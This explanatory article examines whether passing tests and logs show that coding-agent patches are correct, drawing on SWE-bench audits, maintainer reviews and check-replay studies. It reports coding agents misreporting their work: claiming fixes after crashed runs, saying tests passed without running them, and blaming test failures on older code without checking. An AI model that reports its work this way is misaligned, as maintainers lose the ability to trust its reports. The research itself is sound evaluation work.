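# Test results and execution logs as evidence that agent-produced code works

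## What a passing test can and cannot show

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project with little step-by-step human direction. A developer describes a bug or a new feature in ordinary language, and the agent returns changed code. As evidence that the change works, it also returns test results, the output of the commands it ran, and a written summary. A reader without time to read the code line by line has to judge it by that evidence.

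Computer scientists worked out the main limits of testing decades ago. Agents mainly change who does each job. In a conventional project, one person may write the code and another the tests. A coding agent often writes the code, writes or selects the tests, runs them and reports the outcome, so if it misunderstands the task, the mistake can affect both the code and the evidence that the code works.

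### One bug fix from edit to report

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains that she paid for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros. The shop's software maintainer gives the complaint to a coding agent.

The agent finds a line that waives the fee when the total is greater than 50, and changes it to "greater than or equal to". A set of proposed code changes like this is called a patch. The agent then writes a test, a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. This test computes the shipping fee on an order of 50 euros. Its last line, the assertion, makes the test fail unless the fee is zero. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. The project also has thirty older tests, on things like refunds and taxes,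 that are regression-only checks because they pass both before and after the patch. They can reveal that the patch broke something they cover, but they can't show whether the shipping bug is fixed, because they also passed when it was there.

The agent runs the tests with a test runner, a program that collects the tests, executes them and prints a summary such as "31 passed". When the test runner finishes, it also returns a number called the exit status. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. Other programs usually act on this number and ignore the printed text. The stored commands, outputs and exit statuses are the execution record of the agent's run, loosely called its log.

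Next the agent submits the patch as a pull request, which the maintainer can review and merge. This triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that builds each proposed change and runs the tests on its own machine. CI then attaches a status check to the commit, which is the saved version of the code it tested. The status check marks the commit as passed, failed or skipped, and most code-hosting sites show it as a green tick, a red cross or a grey symbol. Finally the agent writes in its work report, "Fixed the free-shipping threshold. All tests pass."

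The maintainer now has a green tick and two short sentences, both several steps away from the customer's complaint.

### The claims behind "all tests pass"

For "all tests pass" to mean that the code does what the customer needs, six claims have to hold:

1. A command ran.
2. It ran on this version of the code.
3. The intended tests executed.
4. The record and the report match the results.
5. The assertions check the required behaviour.
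6. Whoever wrote the code and the tests understood the requirement.

A message that tests passed does not prove that they ran, because a language model can write "all tests pass" without having started a test runner. The error can be harder to notice when the message comes from a script. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) ran a published helper script on a system without npm, the program that should have launched the tests. The script could still end with the message "all tests clean", although no test had begun. Gao deliberately set up the system without npm, so the case shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens.

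The second claim fails when the agent tidies up the file after the tests pass, because the pass applies to the earlier version. It also fails when the runner loads an installed copy of the program instead of the edited files. Gao guards against this by counting a repair as supported only if the latest pass for each required check includes the digest of the final source code. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it.

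A test runner can also finish without running the tests that matter, because a misspelt filter selects none of them or a configuration file makes the runner skip them. Sometimes the patch itself prevents the tests from running. In one of Gao's repair tasks on Django, a Python framework for building websites, an agent edited a function that the test runner calls at startup, and the edit used a name that the file had not imported. The run crashed before reaching either of the two requested test suites, but the agent still claimed a fix. Gao records such outcomes as UNKNOWN rather than pass or fail, which seems right because a test that never started can't show whether the fix works.

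A test run can be recorded as a success even when tests failed. Developers and agents often shorten long test output by piping it into a second command that prints only the last few lines. By default, many command shells then return the exit status of the second command, which succeeds even when tests fail. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe another problem from early research on automatic repair, in which a patched version of the PHP interpreter was used to help judge its own tests. They advise keeping the name and outcome of every test, so that a later reader can tell a skipped test from a completed one.

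An agent can also misreport its test results. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build software features in successive stages and examined the last test run of each stage. That run failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or older than it, but it had first checked by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321.

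In another of Gao's Django tasks, an assertion passed for the wrong reason. Django's commands print text through a wrapper object whose flush function should output any waiting text immediately. Calling it had no effect, and the agents had to fix it. The official test writes a line, calls flush, writes another line, and then asserts that the underlying output was flushed at some point. One agent added a flush to the write function and left the flush function broken. The assertion passed because the two writes had triggered flushes. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call, the patch failed. It also crashed on output objects that accept text but have no flush function, which the old code had handled. A second agent fixed the flush function. Both patches turned the official test from fail to pass, so its result alone could not distinguish them.

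The last claim can be false even when the other five look sound. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, traced an example in cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. An agent had added three functions for registering commands. Later, in a fresh conversation, it was asked to make the three work in combination. It saw that the functions had been added in the latest commit, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. It correctly reported that "all 41 application tests pass", but two of the functions no longer worked on their own, as they had before the redesign. The only tests for that behaviour were in a set that the researchers kept hidden from the agent.

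A good execution record can settle the first four claims. The last two require someone to compare the tests with the requirement, and the log does not contain that comparison.

### Why passes do not add up to a proof

Even if all six claims hold, the tests have tried only some of the possible inputs. The classic statement of this limit, in the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming*, is that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but users need all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for. Anyone who tests the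 circuit without looking at how it works can try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

The remark has exceptions. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested exhaustively, and that a test does establish whether the function is correct for the inputs it tried. If the shop's fee depended only on whether the customer was a member, two tests would cover every input. Real functions seldom have so few inputs, and Dijkstra's multiplier shows that even a finite set can be too large to test exhaustively. Dijkstra proposed that programmers stop treating the program as a black box and structure it so that people can reason about its correctness.

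### Deciding what counts as right

Even an exhaustive test needs a way to judge its results, which testing researchers call an oracle. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of drawing that distinction for a given input. Researchers have made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but generating the correct outputs for them has proved harder.

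Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the answer comes from. It may come from a formal specification or be derived from something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program. Implicit oracles rely on failures, such as crashes, that are wrong for almost any program. Where none of these suffices, a person has to decide. Each source has its own weakness. For example, an oracle based on the old shop program would accept the bug that charges shipping on a 50-euro order.

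The survey also names the two ways an oracle can err, compared with a hypothetical "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. In general, no practical oracle is both. An unsound oracle can let wrong code pass, as in the Django flush case, and an incomplete one can fail correct code, for instance when an assertion requires the exact wording of an error message that nobody had specified.

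A coding agent's oracle is often a set of assertions that the agent wrote itself. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats such tests as evidence for a decision to release software, and examines when that evidence is independent of the code. Wu and colleagues warn that a test written by the same model may rest on the same interpretation of the task as the patch. If the shop's agent misread the 50-euro threshold as applying before discounts instead of after, it would write that mistake into both the program and the assertion, and the test would pass.

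Engineers commonly measure how thorough a set of tests is by its coverage or its mutation score. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. To obtain a mutation score, a tool introduces many small faults into the program, one at a time, and counts the share of these altered versions, or mutants, that make at least one test fail. In the shop program, tests with orders of 20 and 80 euros give the fee calculation full line coverage. But if a tool turns "greater than or equal to" back into "greater than", both tests still pass, and only a test at exactly 50 euros exposes the mutant. Unlike coverage, the mutation score also depends on what the assertions check. Neither measures whether the expected answers are the ones the customer wanted.

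### How far a pass should move belief

A lecture slide from the University of Washington calls Dijkstra's observation accurate "but largely immaterial", because the aim of testing is to build confidence. On that view a pass is a piece of evidence, and one can ask how strong it is. The answer depends on two rates: how often the test passes when the code is right, and how often it passes when the code is wrong. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form in terms of odds, the chance that the code is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

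odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if right) / P(pass if wrong)

Suppose that 60% of an agent's patches for some kind of task are correct, and that a certain test passes 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. Correct patches can fail because an assertion is too strict or because the test is flaky, meaning it can both pass and fail on the same code. Out of 1,000 patches, 570 of the 600 correct ones and 120 of the 400 wrong ones pass, so about 83% of the 690 passing patches are correct. The formula gives the same result, since odds of 1.5 times a ratio of 3.17 give odds of 4.75, or about 83%.

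If a test passes 95% of the time whether or not the code is correct, the likelihood ratio is 1, and belief that the code works stays at 60% after a pass. The empty patch is an extreme example. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared model-written code with the human original for 212 commits, and one of its categories of incorrect code covers cases where the model changed nothing. A regression-only check that passed before such a patch will also pass after it, unless the check is flaky.

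Failing the first test is much stronger evidence than passing it. 30 right patches and 280 wrong ones fail, so a patch that fails has only about a 10% chance of being right. This is a milder form of Dijkstra's asymmetry, since the fault may lie in the test.

Similar calculations appear in research on choosing among many candidate programs. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two pass rates for each test but subtracts one from the other. It calls a test informative if correct code passes it more often than wrong code, uninformative if both pass equally often, and misleading if correct code passes less often. It then gives more weight to tests that seem to separate good programs from bad. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the top-ranked program was correct about five percentage points more often with this weighting than with equal weights. *BACE* (Silva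 and Perera, 2026) treats each test result as a reading from a "noisy sensor" and allows for faulty tests, which can let wrong code pass by coincidence.

The likelihood ratios of several passing tests can be multiplied only if the tests err independently. Two independent tests like the one above would raise belief that a patch is correct from 60% to about 94%. Tests by a single author can share a mistake. Suppose that half of the 400 wrong patches contain slips and the other half rest on a misunderstanding of the task. The agent's own tests catch 80% of the slips, but every misunderstood patch passes because the tests rest on the same misunderstanding. That leaves 240 wrong patches among those that pass, so a pass raises belief to only 70%. Even if the agent added enough tests to catch every slip, a pass would raise belief to only about 74%. Having a different model write the tests may help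 less than expected, as *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) notes that errors remain correlated across model designs and providers.

These figures are invented, but two of the studies above provide enough data to estimate the ratio for real agents. Both graded the agents' work with hidden tests, as does SWE-bench, the most common benchmark for coding agents. The table compares how often work passed the hidden tests overall with how often it passed them when the agent's own tests had passed. The likelihood ratio is the odds in the second case divided by the odds in the first.

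| Study and group | Passed hidden tests, all work | Passed hidden tests, agent's own tests green | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta, all submissions | 91.4% | 91.7% | 1.04 |
| Wang and colleagues, all stages | 50.4% | 52.7% | 1.10 |
| Wang and colleagues, stages after a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% | 1.05 |
| Wang and colleagues, stages after a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% | 1.11 |

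All four ratios are close to 1. An observer could learn far more from whether the previous stage had worked than from whether the agent's tests passed. In a smaller sample of 300 wrong and 300 accepted submissions, Cuadron and Gupta found that the last test run had passed in 78% of the wrong ones and 73% of the accepted ones. The ratio of the accepted rate to the wrong rate is 0.94, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

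Hidden tests can also be wrong, and when they reject correct code, the ratio moves towards 1. Cuadron and Gupta examined 4,787 failed requests, and a second AI model classified 795 of them as failing because a hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Those cases are too many to ignore but are unlikely to account for the whole result. Wang and colleagues inspected 60 stages in which the agent's checks addressed every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In all 60, the first hidden-test expectation that the code failed to meet had a basis in the written specifications or the existing code.

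Cuadron and Gupta attribute the low ratios to agents testing what they wrote rather than what the request asked for. The way agents work probably contributes too. An agent usually runs its tests, fixes what fails, and submits once they pass, so correct and incorrect code both tend to be submitted with passing tests. The testing may still have removed many faults along the way. The ratios measure how much evidence the final pass gives someone who sees only the finished submission, and in these two studies that was very little.

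## SWE-bench fixes that passed the tests and were still wrong

Since 2025, several research groups have re-examined patches that passed the hidden tests in SWE-bench, the benchmark that made this kind of grading standard. All of them found wrong patches among the passing ones, and some also found tests that fail correct patches. Hidden tests ought to be better evidence than an agent's own tests, because someone else wrote them and the agent can't adjust its code to fit them. SWE-bench is well suited to checking this because thousands of passing patches are public and each task comes with a fix that the project's own developers wrote and merged.

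### How the benchmark scores a patch

Each task comes from a GitHub issue, in which a user reported a bug or asked for a feature, and the pull request a developer wrote to resolve it. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and filtered them down to 2,294 tasks. It kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, since a developer who changes the tests has probably added some for that issue.

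The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. It sees neither the developers' fix nor the new tests. When it submits a patch, the scoring program applies both the patch and the developers' test changes to the old copy, inside a container with fixed software versions, and runs the tests. It then checks two lists:

- FAIL_TO_PASS holds the fail-to-pass tests for the developers' fix. They should show whether the patch resolves the issue.
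- PASS_TO_PASS holds the regression-only checks, which should show whether it broke something else.

The patch counts as a success only if every test on both lists passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) follows this official protocol. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks on which it succeeds.

Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that would fail a reasonable fix, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software issues. A separate subset, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 relatively self-contained tasks. Most of the re-examinations use Verified, so the tests they found inadequate had already passed human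 review.

### Behaviour that the tests missed

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. A patch can therefore count as a success even if it breaks something that an existing test in another file covers.

Researchers took 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran every available test file in each project, once with the agent's patch and once with the developers' fix. They ignored tests of coding conventions, such as stray spaces at the end of a line. To exclude flaky tests, they took the tests that only the agent's patch had failed and repeated them 20 times on the developers' fix. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session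 data in an older format, and a test already in the project showed that the result was incompatible with Django's existing function for decoding that format.

Other errors lay outside all the existing tests. To find them, the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff, which does differential testing: it gives two versions of a program the same input and looks for a difference in behaviour. Here one version contains the agent's patch and the other the developers' fix. PatchDiff works in four steps:

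1. It runs the existing tests, records how they reach the patched code, and picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly along the way.
2. It gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how the tests reach it, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If the model's tests don't separate the patches and some fail with both, the model gets up to two rounds to repair them.
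4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

One of the patches PatchDiff exposed was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". With evaluation off, SymPy's function for the imaginary part of a number always returned something that Python treats as true. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part was nonzero. The agent CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both changes stop the crash and pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version rejects the point, as it should, but CodeStory's version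 creates it.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests. A difference is not always an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the correct behaviour. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure object for later use. The agent's patch stopped the crash but left the reloaded figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The developers' fix kept the canvas available, but the issue didn't specify whether a fix had to do so.

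If the sample is typical of the 260, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the three agents' scores by about six percentage points. Counting every uncertain patch as wrong would raise the 11% to about 31%. More testing can't narrow that range much, because no one has decided what the software should do.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used the developers' fix as the oracle. Their tool uses a language model to find where new tests belong, narrowing the search from files to functions to lines, and then to write them. Whenever an agent's patch and the developers' fix gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

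In Seaborn, another plotting library, a wrong fix passed because of a small gap in the original test. The issue asked that a curve-fitting function cope with missing values in its two inputs, x and y, but the test covered only data with values missing from both. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each input separately, then raised an error if their lengths differed. The function therefore fails when a value is missing only from x, which is the kind of data the issue was about.

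The new tests showed that the original tests were inadequate for 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified. On those tasks, 170 of the 599 Lite patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, as did 92 of the 584 in Verified.

### Errors in reading the test log

Some of the wrong verdicts that Yu and colleagues found came from how SWE-bench reads test logs, not from what the tests checked. For each project, a short script extracts the results by searching the test runner's output for patterns. For some Django tests, the log has the test's name on one line and a description followed by "ok" on the next, and the script recorded the description as the name. As a result, one task's PASS_TO_PASS list included a test called "Regression for #9362", which is only a comment about an old bug.

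After the researchers repaired the log-reading scripts, the lists of required tests changed for 164 of the 300 tasks in Lite and 271 of the 500 in Verified. Most of these corrections changed no verdicts, but 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified turned out to have failed a required test. The benchmark itself had not met the earlier condition for trusting a pass, that the record match the results, even though no agent had any influence over the scripts.

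The new tests and the repaired scripts exposed 176 wrong patches in Lite and 169 in Verified that the benchmark had scored as passing. Rescoring changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on the Verified one. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

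### Writing wrong patches to find weak tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues went further in *SWE-ABS* (ICML 2026) by looking for weaknesses in the tests. One stage of their method raises test coverage, and another uses mutants.

In the coverage stage, a language model writes new tests for the issue and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the developers' fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program then uses program slicing to find nearby lines that affect the changed code or depend on it. If the tests don't run some of those lines, the model writes more tests to reach them.

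In the next stage, the model starts from the developers' fix and writes mutants, which are altered versions that still pass the original tests but are meant to contain a subtle error. These mutants are more elaborate than the small, mechanical changes behind an ordinary mutation score. Three models then vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves the same as the developers' fix. If a wrong mutant passes the current tests, the model writes a test to catch it. If a mutant turns out to be equivalent to the fix but fails a test, the model relaxes that test.

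The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Most of the improvement over the model's initial tests came from the mutants, so checking what a line of code produces evidently catches many more faulty patches than just running the line. The initial tests rejected at least one passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. The coverage stage raised that to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251.

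For example, one Django task was to change how Django starts PostgreSQL's command-line program so that it passes the password in an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. Those patches fail if the password in the settings is a number. This is a real fault, but few users would encounter it. The requirement to handle numeric passwords also comes from the developers' fix, and the researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention it.

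This reliance on the developers' fix is the main reason to be cautious about the 19.8%. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests required something specific to the developers' fix. They corrected or removed those requirements. The paper calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues, who audited 33 studies of patch correctness in November 2026, point out that it is a share of tasks and does not measure how often the tests reject a correct patch. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but they had no category for correct patches that the tests had rejected by mistake.

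The team also ran the UTBoost tests on the same patches, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Extra check on passing patches from SWE-bench Verified | Patches | Failed the check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests (Wang, Pradel and Liu) | 877 | 68 | 7.8% |
| Same behaviour as developers' fix, PatchDiff | 877 | 260 | 29.6% |
| UTBoost's tests | 11,041 | 105 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS's tests, leaving out the 53 tasks | 11,041 | 1,683 | 15.2% |
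| SWE-ABS's tests, with the 53 tasks corrected | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% |

Two sets of generated tests were run on the same 11,041 patches, and one rejected about twenty times as many as the other. Some of the extra rejections may be mistakes, but almost certainly not most of them. A low count of wrong patches may only mean that the tests were too weak to find more. Even without the 53 doubtful tasks, the estimate is higher than PatchDiff's 11%, though the two estimates come from different agents as well as different tests.

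### What a maintainer would merge

Extra tests can only check behaviour. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project, and they may notice errors that nobody thought to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to review patches for their own projects. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports their decisions on 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

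Reviewers disagree with one another, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, without telling the maintainers which patches were human-written. The maintainers approved 68% of the human fixes. METR divided the models' approval rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

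Maintainers who asked for changes gave a main reason, which was either wrong behaviour or poor code quality. Patches that behaved wrongly did not properly resolve the issue or broke other code. Those with poor code quality were, for instance, wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Both kinds of fault occurred among the passing patches, so it would be a mistake to conclude that half of those patches don't work. The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core functionality. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. Missing the wrong behaviour is a shortcoming of the tests, but nobody designed them to detect bad style.

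The review also differed from normal practice in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers had no working CI for these old versions of the code, so they may have missed faults that only show up when the code runs. METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them to overlook missing tests, which favours the agents. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually get to revise their work. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and more capable models have appeared since.

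METR had found a similar gap in a much smaller study in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's own staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without further work. Only one of the four passing patches had a fault in its core functionality, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had gaps in their documentation. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable.

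Some reviewer requirements can be turned into tests. For *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected requirements that reviewers raised in real pull requests and built 303 tasks around them in 75 Python projects. A language model planted a bug in each project and wrote functional tests for the bug and constraint tests for the reviewer's requirement. In one task, the program should raise an error when given a data type it can't handle, and the constraint is that the error message must name the type. For every task, the researchers made sure that one patch could pass the functional tests but fail the constraint tests, and that another could pass both.

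Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, but 221 of them (34%) failed the constraint tests, even though the instructions had stated the constraint. When He and colleagues left the constraint out of the instructions, about half of the functionally correct patches failed the constraint tests. All four models fixed the bug itself less often when the constraint was stated, some slightly and some considerably. The tasks are artificial, so the 34% is not an estimate for ordinary projects. But most of the constraints concern things like error handling and data formats, which users and other programs can observe. Whether such a patch is wrong or merely unacceptable depends partly on which requirements someone has written down.

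### Correct patches that fail

Stricter tests risk rejecting correct patches. Wu and colleagues note that adding tests can only shrink the set of passing patches if the patches stay the same. A newly rejected patch may be wrong, in which case the old tests falsely accepted it, or correct, in which case the new tests falsely reject it. The number of rejections alone isn't enough to tell which.

SWE-bench has rejected some correct fixes from the start, because its tests come from pull requests. Developers write such tests to check one particular fix and have no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests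 or description of 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required a particular implementation. One issue was a request for a diagram tool in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, to show the types of variables. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the developers created for their fix and which isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before any assertion runs.

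In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three separate issues in one pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only the described issue fails.

METR's reviewers saw far fewer false rejections. They looked at 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of the issues. The two results are compatible for two reasons. OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. METR's maintainers could also reject a working patch because of its style, and METR would not have counted that patch as a false rejection. Even if all the tasks OpenAI left out were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. The true share is probably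 higher but well below 59.4%.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce parts of a developers' fix or details of the task description from memory. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. An agent that reasoned only from the description would probably have failed. Passing a task like this is better evidence of what was in the training data than of the agent's ability to fix bugs.

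Wu and colleagues describe a study of older repair programs that gives a better idea of how often a strict check goes wrong. The study used generated tests to compare 638 patches for Java bugs with the developers' fixes. The tests flagged 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong, and 16 of the 257 labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those 16 were in fact wrong, so the tests wrongly rejected only six correct patches, or about 2%.

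Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In another study from the audit, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 (62%). This is one reason Wu and colleagues want evaluations to keep "uncertain" as a separate verdict, and to report how many correct patches a check retains as well as how many wrong ones it catches.

Tests can pass wrong patches and fail correct ones, and both errors affect how much a pass should raise confidence in a patch. The leading agent in the SWE-ABS study passed 394 of the 500 tasks, and the strengthened tests accepted 311 of those patches. If the strengthened tests judged all 394 correctly and the 106 failing patches were all wrong, then every correct patch passed, along with 83 of the 189 wrong ones. A correct patch was then about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If half of the failing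 patches were correct, that likelihood ratio drops to 1.4. About 79% of the passing patches are correct in both cases, but in the second, 73% of all the agent's patches were correct, so a pass raises the probability that a patch is correct only from 73% to 79%.

### Where the benchmark stands

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best models had reached about 81%. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and more programming languages. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in Pro were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

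SWE-bench Pro's tests also let wrong patches through. The engineers who reviewed it for OpenAI named low test coverage, which allows incomplete fixes to pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. When the SWE-ABS team strengthened the tests for 150 sampled Pro tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original ones in 97 of the tasks, according to Yu and colleagues' ICML slides. That is a higher share than on Verified, although agents find Pro's tasks much harder.

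Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, still runs 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks on new models, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI has called for experienced software developers to build new benchmarks specifically to test models, instead of adapting tests written to check a single pull request.

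## Replaying an agent's own checks on the unfixed code

SWE-bench runs its hidden tests only on the finished patch. By then the agent has usually run many checks of its own, and outside a benchmark these may be the only evidence a maintainer gets. A simple way to judge a passing check is to rerun it on the unfixed code. If it passes there too, it could not have detected the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, replayed thousands of checks and found that nearly half of the passing ones also passed on the unfixed code.

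### How the replay works

Xu and Wu give the example of a date-formatting function that mishandles locales, the settings for a user's language and region. An agent edits the function, then writes a test asserting that the output is a string. The test passes, but the buggy function also returned a string, so the agent has confirmed that the output type didn't change and has no evidence about whether it fixed the locale bug.

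To find such cases automatically, the researchers' program does the following:

1. It intercepts every shell command that the agent runs after its first change to the software itself. If the command is a check, the program saves the command, its output, its exit status and the exact state of the files.
2. It splits the agent's changes into production changes, which affect the software, and test changes, such as new test files, helper scripts and sample data.
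3. It adds the test changes to three versions of the software and repeats the command on each. The versions are the original buggy code, the agent's code at the moment of the check (the candidate), and the developers' fix.

Splitting the changes lets the program combine the agent's new test with the old production code. But a test that imports a function the agent has just added crashes on the old code whether or not it relates to the bug, so Xu and Wu mark it as not comparable instead of failed. Each replay starts in a fresh container. If a check passed for the agent but fails when replayed on the same candidate, they count it as flaky and leave it out.

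A check's results on the three versions determine its role. Only the string example in the table comes from Xu and Wu. The others are hypothetical tests of the same function, written as if it printed "March" for German users who should see "März".

| Role | Buggy code | Candidate | Developers' fix | Checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-aligned bug-discriminating | Fail | Pass | Pass | 1,007 | The German date contains "März" |
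| Candidate-specific | Fail | Pass | Fail | 370 | The German date is exactly "3. März", but the developers print "03. März" |
| Regression-only | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1,141 | The output is a string |
| Misleading | Pass | Pass | Fail | 30 | An unknown locale falls back to English, but the developers' fix raises an error |
| Diagnostic negative | Any | No pass for the agent | Any | 797 | |
| Not comparable | No usable result here or on the developers' fix | Pass | No usable result here or on the buggy code | 370 | |
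| Flaky | Any | Pass for the agent, fail on replay | Any | 15 | |

"Gold" is the researchers' name for the developers' fix.

### What the passing checks could detect

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks from 64 projects. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of newer issues that the model is less likely to have seen in training. The 643 completed runs produced 3,730 checks. Of these, 2,548 passed when the agent ran them and gave usable results in the replays, and 46.0% of those also passed on the buggy code.

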